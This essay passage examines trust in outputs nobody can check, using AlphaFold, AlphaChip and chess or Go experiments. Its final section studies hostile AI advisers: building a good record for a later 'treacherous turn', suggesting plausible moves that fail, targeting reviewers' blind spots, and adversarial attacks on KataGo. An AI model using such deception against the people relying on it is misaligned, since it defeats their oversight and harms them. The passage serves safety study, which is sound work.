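| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The confidence score is useful, since errors become more common as it falls. But one in ten of the positions predicted with the most confidence was wrong by more than the width of an atom. Some of these errors may reflect real flexibility in the protein, because 5% of positions differ by that much when laboratories crystallise the same protein in two different ways.

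Side chains matter in drug design because they often determine what a protein binds to. At least 7% of the predicted side chains with scores of 70 or more conflicted with the X-ray data, and the true figure could be as high as 20%. The predictions were no better for the residues that mattered most. The laboratories had discussed 733 residues by name in papers about these proteins, and AlphaFold 2 got the side chains of 53 of them wrong, which is also 7%.

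Suppose ten residues line the pocket where a drug is meant to bind. If each side chain has a 7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 52%. Real errors probably cluster, so some pockets will be entirely right and others badly wrong. AlphaFold 2 also doesn't take the drug into account, even though binding can change the pocket's shape.

AlphaFold 2 gave a confidence score above 90 to 86% of the residues in these proteins, but to only 36% of the residues in human proteins as a whole. Some of the lower-scoring human residues have no fixed shape to predict. Even so, a biologist who picks a human protein at random should expect less of its predicted structure to be reliable than in this sample.

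### One prediction from start to finish

When a protein crystal scatters X-rays, a detector measures the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase, meaning where in its cycle the wave was when it arrived. Researchers need both to calculate the protein's electron density map. In a technique called molecular replacement, they take approximate phases from a model that closely resembles the protein. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, AlphaFold's predictions have worked as models for this technique even where every model based on known structures had failed.

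An error in the prediction could come to light at several stages:

1. **Trimming:** The researchers remove parts with low confidence scores.
2. **Placement:** They look for a position in the crystal where the prediction would account for the measurements. If the fold is badly wrong, they probably won't find one.
3. **The electron map:** If one part is wrong, its atoms may sit where the map shows almost no electrons. In one of Terwilliger and colleagues' structures, the map averaged 2.8 units at the atoms of a side chain in the published model and only 0.1 at the predicted ones.
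4. **Rebuilding:** The researchers correct the model to fit the map. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a tool that alternates between rebuilding the model and making a new prediction.
5. **Held-back data:** They set aside some of the X-ray measurements at the start and see how well the finished model predicts them.

The last check is especially important because the first map gets its phases from the prediction, so it can make the prediction look more accurate than it is. After these checks, the laboratory has good reason to believe the structure, even if nobody can explain how AlphaFold produced the initial prediction.

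The checks are weaker when a drug company uses the same prediction to choose a target. Its chemists might find a promising pocket, use a program to fit thousands of small molecules into it, and make the best candidates. If the pocket is wrong, the molecules probably won't bind and the company loses some time and money. If one binds, it still has to go through staged trials before doctors can prescribe it. But if the prediction misses a real pocket, the company drops the target, nobody makes a molecule for it, and people may never notice the mistake.

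### Discovery and justification

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that scientists can use an opaque network without losing rigour if it only helps them find an idea. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification, where they give reasons to believe it. If those reasons don't depend on the network, it doesn't matter that nobody understands it.

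In one of his examples, from the mathematics of knots, researchers suspected that a knot's geometry was related to an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Three of the measurements accounted for most of its success. The mathematicians used them to guess a formula, found counterexamples, revised it, and proved the result. The proof doesn't involve the network, and its validity doesn't depend on where the idea came from.

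In his other example, a network predicted the locations of aftershocks much better than existing theory did. Researchers compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three quantities that explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists can now judge a theory that uses those quantities by the usual standards of their field.

The crystal structure fits this pattern well. Terwilliger and colleagues call AlphaFold's predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses", and the justification comes from the X-ray data. Duede's argument also fits the weak reading of the unverifiable-plan argument, because he doesn't claim that looking at the network's output justifies it.

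However, he doesn't think this defends every use of AlphaFold. In a footnote he uses protein folding to show that opacity is a problem when people treat a network's output as a finding in itself. He accepts that past success is a good enough reason to pursue an idea, but says it usually falls short of what a discipline requires before it accepts a result. Durán and Formanek would probably give past success more weight, since they count a method's history as one ground for trusting its results. The CASP trials seem to support a middle position, because they are good evidence that a confident prediction has roughly the right fold, but much weaker evidence that a particular side chain points the right way.

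The abandoned drug target shows a gap in Duede's account, because hypotheses are justified later only if somebody pursues them. If the network in the knot study had done no better than chance, the mathematicians might have given up on a true conjecture, with no later proof to show them their mistake. With an honest source, the harm is some missed discoveries, and people also miss discoveries when they rely on their own intuition.

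### When no experiment follows

Most predicted protein structures will never be tested by experiment. By 2021, decades of laboratory work had covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, 2021). By 2023, AlphaFold's public database held predictions for about 200 million sequences. Its maintainers and their partners have since added almost two million predicted structures of proteins bound together (The Scientist, *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*). An atlas from another program, ESMFold2, adds many more predictions (Callaway and Naddaf, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, 2026).

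Researchers can search these collections for patterns without studying any one protein closely. Suppose they survey a million predicted structures for a certain kind of pocket. If 1% of the proteins have it, and the predictions show it in 90% of those and in 2% of the rest, the survey finds 9,000 real pockets and 19,800 false ones. If the researchers publish the total, they will report nearly three times as many pockets as there are.

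The error rate of predictions is much easier to measure than the harm the errors do. A published count that is three times too high causes no obvious failure, and other researchers may build on it for years. So an absence of reported harm from surveys like this would be weak evidence that they are safe.

Under Duede's distinction, the count is a finding and needs its own justification. The researchers could provide one without solving a million structures, by picking 100 of the 28,800 apparent pockets at random and testing those in the laboratory. If about 31 were real, they could estimate that roughly 9,000 of the 28,800 were. They would still need a second sample to estimate how many pockets the predictions had missed.

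To train AlphaFold 2, Jumper and colleagues used an earlier version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained the network again on these and measured structures together. Nobody had to check the predictions one by one, because tests against measured structures showed that the new network was considerably more accurate. People can therefore use unchecked outputs in bulk if they measure the end result.

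Other uses affect particular people. NVIDIA's *How to Accelerate Protein Structure Prediction at Proteome-Scale* lists "variant interpretation", or working out what a genetic mutation does, among the uses for the new structures. A geneticist might look at a predicted structure to judge whether a patient's mutation damages a protein. If she is wrong, the patient could go without treatment, and it might take years for anyone to notice. She would normally have other evidence, such as the patient's symptoms and whether relatives with the mutation are ill. If she relied on the prediction alone, the unverifiable-plan argument would rightly count against doing so, because inspecting the structure herself would add little evidence and AlphaFold's record of predicting shapes doesn't show how well those shapes predict disease.

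### Designing a protein to do something

Yudkowsky's 2012 example of a DNA sequence for a cancer cure was about design rather than structure prediction. A structure predictor selects the shape that a given protein probably has, whereas a designer selects a new protein for its intended effect, which is closer to what a planner does.

In November 2026, OpenAI published laboratory results for proteins designed by its general-purpose model GPT-6.2. The researchers gave the model the structures of five medically important proteins and asked for small proteins that would attach to them. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates (10.9%) bound to their targets. Eighteen of those bound to the same target, while another target had only one successful candidate.

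Success depended heavily on how much the researchers supplied. When GPT-6.2 redesigned the binding loops of antibodies that already worked, 128 of 182 (70%) still bound. When it wrote new sequences for known small binding proteins, 75 of 88 worked for one target but only 8 of 59 for another. For three shapes nobody had made before, 14 of 107 worked. Someone who had seen only the antibody results would have been far too optimistic about the new shapes.

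OpenAI reported all these figures itself, in a paper that other scientists had not yet reviewed. Infobae notes that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported higher success rates, although the rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs and what they count as binding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* says that specialised models helped GPT-6.2 to supply the sequences and choose the candidates in the first experiment.

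That filtering also tests whether predicted structures are a good basis for approving designs. The researchers used software to predict whether each design would fold as intended, to help decide which ones to make. Almost nine in ten of the candidates they chose still failed to bind. Some may have folded correctly and failed for another reason. But picking the best-scoring designs from a large number also tends to favour designs whose scores are too high, so a predictor that is reliable for natural proteins may be less reliable for designs selected using its scores.

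The low success rate matters little because the laboratory can test hundreds of candidates and throw away the failures, which a government couldn't do with pandemic plans. The binding test also measures only whether a protein attaches to its target. As Kasanmascheff points out in *OpenAI*, a protein can do that without changing what the target does. It could also attach to something else in the body and cause harm, which a test against the intended target alone wouldn't detect.

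## Optimized chip layouts

Engineers can test a chip layout much more thoroughly than a biologist can test a designed protein, because people chose the components, wrote the rules for combining them and know what the finished circuit should calculate. Google has made several generations of chips with layouts from an AI system. The two sides in the long dispute about that system disagree about whether its layouts are better than those from older methods, but neither claims that the chips don't work.

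### How AlphaChip places components

Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a unit that does calculations. For each block, engineers start with a netlist, which lists the components and the connections between them. The large components, called macros, are mostly memories. A block can also contain millions of small components called standard cells, which are simple logic gates.

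The placement problem is to position the macros without overlap so that the standard cells and wires fit well around them. There are more than 10²⁹⁰ ways to arrange a hundred macros on a grid of 900 squares, though in many of them some macros would overlap.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. Google DeepMind named their method AlphaChip in 2024. A neural network starts with an empty area and places one macro at a time. A simpler program then positions clusters of standard cells by treating the wires between them as springs. Only then does the network receive its reward:

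*R* = −(*W* + λ*D* + γ*C*)

*W* is the estimated length of the wires. *D* is density, or how tightly packed the fullest areas are, and *C* is congestion, or how much of the wiring space the busiest areas use up. The weights λ and γ set how much density and congestion count. If *W* is 0.1, *D* is 0.5, *C* is 0.9 and both weights are 0.5, the reward is −0.8.

To estimate the wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each group of connected components and adds its width to its height. If three connected components sit at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8.

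Engineers ultimately want a fast, small chip that uses little power. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) say in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work, that the true reward would be the output of a commercial design tool. But the tool takes many hours to evaluate one layout, and training the network requires hundreds of thousands of examples. At ten hours each, a single copy of the tool would take about 114 years to evaluate 100,000 layouts.

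A program can calculate the substitutes in a fraction of the time. Shorter wires tend to use less power and deliver signals sooner, and a layout that is too dense or congested may leave no room for some of the wires. (The 2020 version rewarded only wirelength and congestion, and treated density as a fixed limit.)

Like a chess engine's score, this reward doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to the output, but it doesn't measure whether signals arrive on time.

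### What the checks establish

An engineer can check a chip layout without knowing why the network put a memory in one corner. She can run the checks once commercial software has placed the standard cells, added the power supply and clock, and routed the wires.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design rules | The factory can make these shapes at these spacings | Whether the circuit does anything useful |
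| Timing analysis | Signals arrive before the next tick of the clock, according to models of the transistors and wires | Whether the logic is right and the models are accurate |
| Equivalence to the specification | The circuit calculates the function the engineers specified | Whether they specified what they wanted |
| Tests on finished chips | Each chip gives the right outputs for the chosen inputs, at the speeds and temperatures tested | Other inputs and conditions, and how the chip will age |

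A layout can pass the manufacturing checks but fail the timing check. Suppose the clock ticks every 1,300 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) but the slowest signal takes 1,530. The factory could make the chip, but it would produce wrong results at that speed. The engineers would have to improve the layout or slow the clock from about 770 million ticks per second to about 650 million.

Equivalence checking covers many more inputs than tests on finished chips can. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying a billion of them per second would take about 10²² years. Software can instead prove that two descriptions of the circuit give the same answer for every input. However, this proof would not catch a mistake in the specification, such as rounding down when the engineers needed to round to the nearest whole number, or a function that someone had deliberately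 hidden there.

Placement is easier to check than most design work because it changes where the components go, not what they are supposed to calculate. A bad placement can make a block slow or wasteful, or leave no room for its wires, but engineers can find these problems before manufacturing.

Chip layouts are a weaker counterexample than chess moves to a ban on acting on outputs nobody can check, because engineers check a layout before they use it, even though they can't retrace the network's search. Engineers can't tell from these checks whether a better layout was available.

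### Are the layouts better?

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed in 2021 that their method could produce chip layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts on all the key measures. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the results "superhuman". *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) counts 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive versions of the TPU, Google's AI chip.

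Their most direct evidence is a comparison from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by human experts. It beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. If AlphaChip and the first program were equally good, AlphaChip would win at least 13 of the 17 untied comparisons only about 2.5% of the time.

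Outsiders can't repeat this study because Google hasn't released the blocks. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) instead tested Google's published code on public designs, after rebuilding some missing parts. It found that commercial software and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, both produced better layouts. Annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeping those that help and some that don't, though it keeps unhelpful changes less often as it runs.

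In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), the chip-design researcher Igor Markov argues that the 2021 paper compared AlphaChip with weak versions of competing methods and reported results for only five TPU blocks. The 2021 paper also claimed improvements in timing, although the reward doesn't measure timing. Markov thinks Google's use of the layouts proves little, because companies often use their own tools even when better ones exist, and many blocks don't limit the speed of the whole chip.

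Goldie and colleagues reply that the 2023 study tested a weakened version of their method. It skipped pre-training, in which the network is first trained on other blocks. They compare this to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, before it had been trained on any games. The study also used about a twentieth as many programs to collect experience, stopped training too early and relied on older chip technologies. They call it absurd to suggest that Google would put inferior layouts in its TPUs, since the chips matter far more to the company than a research paper.

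Both sides have something at stake. Goldie and colleagues invented AlphaChip. Kahng helped develop one of the programs they claimed it beat, and Markov worked for a company that sells competing software. Markov also alleged misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. They say the journal *Nature* investigated, found little that needed correcting and published an addendum.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues answered most of the technical objections with *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025 after peer review. They used the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, ran about ten times as many collection programs as before, trained for twice as long and added designs in a newer technology.

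They compared the methods on three designs in three technologies. Annealing got the best score on AlphaChip's own reward in six of the nine cases, although the pre-trained AlphaChip had better total timing than annealing in six. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five cases out of six. The results for one large processor block show how misleading the reward can be:

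| Method | Cost AlphaChip minimises (−*R*) | Total wire | Power | Slowest signal late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4.51 W | 230 ps |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4.57 W | 230 ps |
| Commercial software | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4.43 W | 144 ps |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4.47 W | 97 ps |

The human expert's layout had the worst cost score but the best timing. AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours on this block, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than three for the commercial software.

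To see how well the reward predicts what engineers want, Cheng and colleagues compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of a smaller block. In a random pair, the layout with the better reward had shorter wires about 70% of the time, but better total timing only about 55% of the time. All 30 layouts had fairly good rewards, so the reward may still separate good layouts from terrible ones. Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar restriction in the 2023 study.

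Timing results also vary a lot between runs. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch three times with identical settings, the delays of the late signals totaled 164, 228 and 355 nanoseconds. Someone who compares only one run of each method could easily misjudge which method is better.

The public evidence counts against the claim that AlphaChip is generally superhuman. By November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study from outside Google that had reproduced the 2021 results, though Goldie and colleagues say another team at Google did. AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks, which resemble its training data. The updated assessment aimed to test the original claims, so it left out the newer program Google now recommends for placing standard cells. Google could help settle the question by publishing more results, but when Communications of the ACM asked Google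 and DeepMind for benchmarks, they didn't provide any.

Other researchers are trying to improve the reward. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that a good placement also depends on factors such as power delivery and electrical characteristics, and favours learning the reward from experts' finished layouts. This might bring the reward closer to what engineers want, but would make it harder to say exactly what the network was selecting for.

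Showing that a layout works is much easier than showing that it is better than the alternatives. Engineers can check whether it works by running tests on that layout alone, which give a clear answer. To show that it is better, they have to choose which rival methods to include, how much computing each may use, how many runs to average and how to weigh power against speed. The AlphaChip dispute involved most of these choices.

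Google can use AlphaChip safely without settling the dispute, because it only needs to know that the layouts work. If annealing would have done better, Google's chips are a little slower or a little less power-efficient than they could be, and perhaps nobody will notice. Even so, Goldie and colleagues say they needed a long time to win the TPU team's trust after AlphaChip began to beat human experts on the measurements. A government choosing a pandemic plan would care much more about whether a better one existed, because more people could die under an inferior plan. It also couldn't try two plans on the same pandemic.

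### Circuits that work for unknown reasons

AlphaChip arranges components that engineers already understand. Radio-frequency circuits send and receive wireless signals, and the shape of their metal determines much of what they do. Engineers usually build them from a small set of familiar shapes.

In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University and his colleagues described a way to design the shapes from scratch by dividing an area into small squares, each either metal or empty. Even a 20-by-20 grid allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns. A neural network estimates how signals will travel through a pattern, which is much faster than running a full simulation. A search program then uses these estimates to find a pattern that behaves as required.

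The resulting shapes look random, and Sengupta said that humans can't really understand them. But his team could simulate the electromagnetic fields in the chosen designs, then test the designs by building circuits and measuring them.

A measurement shows how a chip behaves only under the conditions tested. An amplifier that works well at the intended frequencies might emit an unwanted signal at another. Engineers know which faults to look for in a familiar layout, but they have to test an unexplained one more widely and may still miss the frequency where the unwanted signal appears.

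An experiment from the 1990s shows how a narrow test can mislead. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a slow electrical signal from one ten times as fast. He used 100 cells of a chip whose connections a computer can rearrange. The computer started with random arrangements, tested each on the real chip, and combined and altered the best ones. After thousands of rounds, it produced a circuit that did the job without a clock, which engineers would normally use to measure time.

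Some of the cells had no connection to the output, even indirectly, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They were apparently influencing their neighbours through some physical effect that a wiring diagram doesn't show. The circuit also did worse in another part of the same chip, and it was reliable only within the range of about ten degrees Celsius in which it had evolved.

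Thompson selected circuits for their performance on one part of one chip at roughly one temperature, so the search could exploit anything that helped under those conditions. An engineer who inspected the wiring diagram might have removed cells that looked useless and damaged a working circuit, while one who saw only the test results might have put the design in a thousand other chips, where many copies could have failed. Thompson later evolved more robust circuits by testing candidates on several chips at different temperatures.

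Ordinary chip design avoids much of this trouble by ruling out some designs. Engineers use standard components, keep them far enough apart and make signals wait for a clock, so that their models can predict what the chip will do. They would reject Thompson's circuit even if it worked perfectly on the test bench. So the known rules that make a chip layout easy to check are partly ones that engineers impose on themselves. A planner that must deal with the public can't make people as predictable as standard components.

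### Changing the logic

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, went further than AlphaChip by changing the circuit itself. Its language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the code for an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices. Google's engineers confirmed that the new version was still correct, and the company planned to use it in a future TPU.

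A mistake here could have made the chip give wrong answers, so checking the logic mattered much more than it does for a new placement. Suppose a circuit stores a number in eight bits, but the engineers assume the number never exceeds 15. Four bits are then enough, and software can prove that the smaller circuit gives the same results for every number from 0 to 15. If another part of the chip sometimes sends a 16, the smaller circuit will store it incorrectly even though the proof is valid. So the engineers also have to check that no number above 15 can arrive.

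DeepMind reported that software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving. The engineers had good evidence that AlphaEvolve's change was correct, but the finished chip might have been just as efficient without it.

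## What changes when the source is hostile or can act outside its task

The chess engine, the structure predictor and the layout program all do what their users want, and each can produce only one kind of output. Either condition could fail even if the task stayed the same. For example, a chess adviser might want the player to lose while still suggesting chess moves. A system that wanted her to win might do something other than play chess.

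### A chess adviser that may be hostile

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment that changes only the adviser's aim. At the start of a game, a player gets an AI adviser much better at chess than she is. A random draw decides whether it tries to help her win or make her lose. She knows the odds but not the result of the draw, and the odds are bad enough that always ignoring the adviser would be better than always obeying it.

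Suppose a player wins half her games when she plays alone, 95% if she follows every suggestion from a friendly adviser, and 5% if she follows every suggestion from a hostile one. If she has a 40% chance of getting the friendly adviser, she wins only 41% of her games by always obeying. The experiment would show whether she can do better than 50% by choosing when to listen.

The player would pick a move before hearing the advice, then either keep it or switch to the adviser's suggestion, so researchers could see whether the advice had any effect. Training the advisers would take millions of games, so programs would play every part at first, and people could take over as the player later. Miller and colleagues especially want to know how likely a friendly adviser must be before the advice is worth listening to at all. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for AI safety than one of 20%.

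A hostile adviser can't suggest obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to suggest moves that look good to her but turn out badly a few moves later, so it has to understand how people see the board. An ordinary engine chooses moves without regard to their effect on the player.

A hostile adviser could say anything a friendly one says, so a friendly adviser may have to pass over the best move for one whose strength the player can recognise. The correspondence player is right to sacrifice her rook on her engine's recommendation. If there were a 60% chance that her adviser wanted her to lose, she would usually be right to refuse, even though the move, the position and her understanding of both were the same. The weak reading of the unverifiable-plan argument predicts this difference, because only her grounds for trusting the source have changed.

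A hostile adviser can do little harm on some tasks because the advice is easy to check. Miller and colleagues imagine a player who chooses the inputs to a mathematical function and receives the output as her payoff. If she can easily calculate the output herself, bad advice only wastes a little of her time. Similarly, if someone suggests 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, she can check by multiplying them, whoever made the suggestion.

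If someone can only estimate the output, a hostile source will look for inputs where the estimate is much too high. A partial check may therefore fail against a hostile source, though a certificate still works. Reviewers who approve only 10% of plans with honest mistakes might approve nearly all the bad plans from a source that knew what they tended to miss.

The protein and chip cases also become less safe. A hostile structure predictor couldn't change a crystallographer's X-ray measurements, but it could hide a promising binding pocket from a drug company without anyone noticing. A chip can carry hidden functions that ordinary testing misses.

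### When a good record is evidence of good intentions

Miller and colleagues use a guessing game to show when an adviser can earn trust. A player must open two of many doors. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The adviser knows where everything is and names a door before each choice.

If friendly advisers are common enough, a friendly one will name the great prize first. A hostile one won't, because it could then only keep the player from the small prize. So if the player finds the great prize behind the first door, she can trust the second suggestion.

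Suppose another door hides a trap that works only if she opens that door second, and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. Even a hostile adviser will now send her to the great prize first, so that she trusts it when it sends her to the trap. She can no longer learn anything about the adviser from her success with the first door.

If the great prize is worth 10, the small one 1 and the trap −100, a hostile adviser will let a player win 10 in order to make her lose 100. A player who has just won the great prize should therefore follow the second suggestion only if she was already about 99% sure that her adviser was friendly. If she picks a door at random instead, she will probably get nothing, but that is much better than risking the trap.

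The same reasoning applies to a chess engine's record. A hostile engine that gave every game equal weight wouldn't help its user win 3,000 games to make her lose one, so those wins are good evidence that her engine isn't hostile in that way. But if she bets her house on the next game, making her lose it might matter more to a hostile engine than all the earlier games together, and the record doesn't rule out an engine that helped her win those games for that purpose.

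A limit on losses therefore lets her survive a failure and gives a hostile source less reason to build up a good record in order to betray her later. A planner that helped a government with thousands of minor tasks might give up very little compared with what it could gain by betraying that government on one pandemic plan. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of sudden change a "treacherous turn", and Miller and colleagues hope that chess experiments might let people observe something similar.

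They proposed the experiment but didn't run it. They point out that it wouldn't prepare anyone for an AI that could manipulate people into acting against their own interests. They also worry that developers who had outsmarted a chess adviser might think they could handle a much more general system.

### Deception Chess

In 2023 Yudkowsky suggested a test in which a chess player gets advice from three experts, two of whom are lying. A forum user called Zane organised two games and described the first in *Deception Chess* (2023). The advisers were people, and the opponent was a computer program.

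| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, roughly 800–900 on the US Chess Federation's scale | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | One honest, two lying, roughly 1500–1600 | One honest, two lying, roughly 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Probably about 1200–1300 | Officially 1400, probably weaker |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |
| Guess about the advisers | 70% confident that a liar was the honest one | Identified both liars after learning there were two |

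By the Elo formula, a player rated 850 should score about 9 points in 100 games against an opponent rated 1250. So Alex's win suggests that the advice helped him, even though most of his advisers wanted him to lose and he misjudged who was helping him.

Alex said he tried to judge the moves rather than the advisers. He gave heavy weight to moves that all three recommended and avoided positions that looked risky. The advisers often suggested moves that he could see were good but wouldn't have considered himself, which fits Christiano's view that evaluation is easier than generation. His caution also made him reject good advice. Late in the game, the honest adviser recommended a pawn advance that would have led to a winning endgame, but the advance looked like a sacrifice, so Alex played something else.

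Aphyer, the liar Alex trusted, had planned to be honest for most of the game and betray him near the end. The computer played so badly that the game ended too soon for this to work. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough.

Aphyer also helped Alex by accident. When the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move, Aphyer invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played a safer move. An engine later showed that the worry was correct, so the lie had probably saved Alex from a serious blunder. Zane pointed out that nobody should expect a hostile AI to make that kind of mistake.

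The second game had the opposite outcome. Max was running out of time when one of the liars urged him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder, but Max took the rook and immediately lost his queen. Afterwards he said he was sure the adviser who recommended the capture had been lying, though he may have realised it only after losing the queen.

Zane thought the larger difference in skill had helped the liars. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two with a beginner, so they argued about general strategy, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions. But Max was also confused about chess notation, and one commenter thought he would have lost even with three honest advisers. Another replied that officials who take advice from AI will be confused too, so the experiment should include confusion.

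Nobody played either game without advice or with only honest advisers, so we can't tell how much the lies mattered. Even if you treat Alex and Max as the same player, one win in two games is consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

A commenter noticed that the player could defeat the liars with enough time. Before each move, she could have the advisers play complete games against one another, then copy whoever won most often. A liar can win those games only by making good moves. Zane didn't allow this, because nobody can first test a plan for advanced AI in a distant galaxy. The restriction made the game less like ordinary chess, where a player can run as many trial games as she likes, and more like the pandemic plan.

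A hostile adviser may also need to lie only once. In the matches that Keren ran, one well-timed move from a strong engine helped a weak one a great deal. He measured help rather than sabotage, but if a few positions decide most games, a hostile adviser could be honest in all the others. Hostile advice can also do much more damage than honest but bad advice. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* that one hostile member of a chess-playing team of AI agents harmed the team about three times as much as one that was honest but weak.

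### Questioning the advisers

A player might hope to expose a liar by asking questions. In *AI debate* (2023), Richard Willis wrote arguments for an honest and a deceptive adviser in two positions and asked readers which to trust. In one of the positions, readers could question both advisers.

One reader, who guessed their rating at about 1450 on Chess.com, asked several questions and ended up 75% confident in the deceptive adviser. Its move left White about two pawns behind, while the honest adviser's move would have left White two pawns ahead. The reader had also asked about two other moves, either of which would have kept the game level, so ignoring both advisers and playing one of those would have been better than trusting the deceptive one.

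The reader had focused on one reply to the deceptive adviser's move and never asked the honest adviser about the pawn capture that refuted it. Even after going through the refutation with an engine, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning six moves later. Willis thought that asking about the capture would have shown that the advisers disagreed, but that the reader would still have had to decide which one to believe.

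In the other position, the same reader first sided with the honest adviser, then lost trust in it because its explanation involved a long line of moves that was impossible to follow. Willis admitted that the two recommended moves were close in strength, so choosing the weaker one didn't matter much. But the reader's reason for changing sides is worrying, because it shows that when the truth is complicated, an honest explanation can look more suspicious than a simple lie.

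Questioning made this reader more confident but led them to the wrong answer. This is only one case, and cleverer questions might have worked. The reader said afterwards that they would have needed at least two more questions for the honest adviser, and probably more. They also knew that the two advisers disagreed and that at least one was lying, an advantage that a government might not have.

### Superhuman Go programs under attack

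A source can also fail because someone else is hostile. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo was still playing to win, so someone using it for advice would have had an honest adviser even though their opponent was hostile.

Wang and colleagues trained attackers to beat the Go program KataGo by playing against a fixed copy of it, rather than against themselves as most Go programs do. This took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the main attacker won 72% of its games.

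Most amateurs can beat the attackers at Go. The main attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, and KataGo doesn't detect that the ring is in danger until it is too late. Human experts have learned to do this without a computer's help, and it also works against several other superhuman programs.

A score of 97% corresponds to an advantage of about 600 Elo points, so the Elo formula would rank the attacker far above KataGo and therefore above every human. That ranking is wrong because the formula assumes all players can be placed on one scale. Relying on a track record requires a similar assumption. If KataGo had beaten professionals 3,000 times in a row, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about one in a thousand, but only against similar opponents. An opponent who searches for its weaknesses can make it fail almost every time.

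KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own. In one, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and a defender learned to resist the attacks. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

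Each defence that used attacks for training worked well against the attacks in its training. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, and the final defender from the nine rounds rarely lost to earlier attackers. But new attackers beat both:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing, compared with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions | 92% with a variant of the old trick | 8% |
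| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 90% with another variant | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% with a third variant | Under 5% |

The ring trick also beat the program with the new type of network. More search helped, but even when the defenders examined 65,536 positions per move, attackers won 56% of games against KataGo's strongest network from May 2024 and 42% against the final defender from the nine rounds.

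Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to handle a trick that none of them tries. People see only slight differences between the variants and find them about equally easy to defend against. The programs apparently learned to resist particular versions of the trick without learning what the versions had in common.

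This complicates the claim that a weaker reviewer adds nothing. A novice can easily learn to defend against the ring trick, and one who had learned it might save a superhuman program from losing. She couldn't tell whether most of the program's moves were good, but she would evaluate these positions more accurately than it does. Similarly, people reviewing a plan might catch a few serious mistakes of a kind they recognise, even if they couldn't judge the rest of it.

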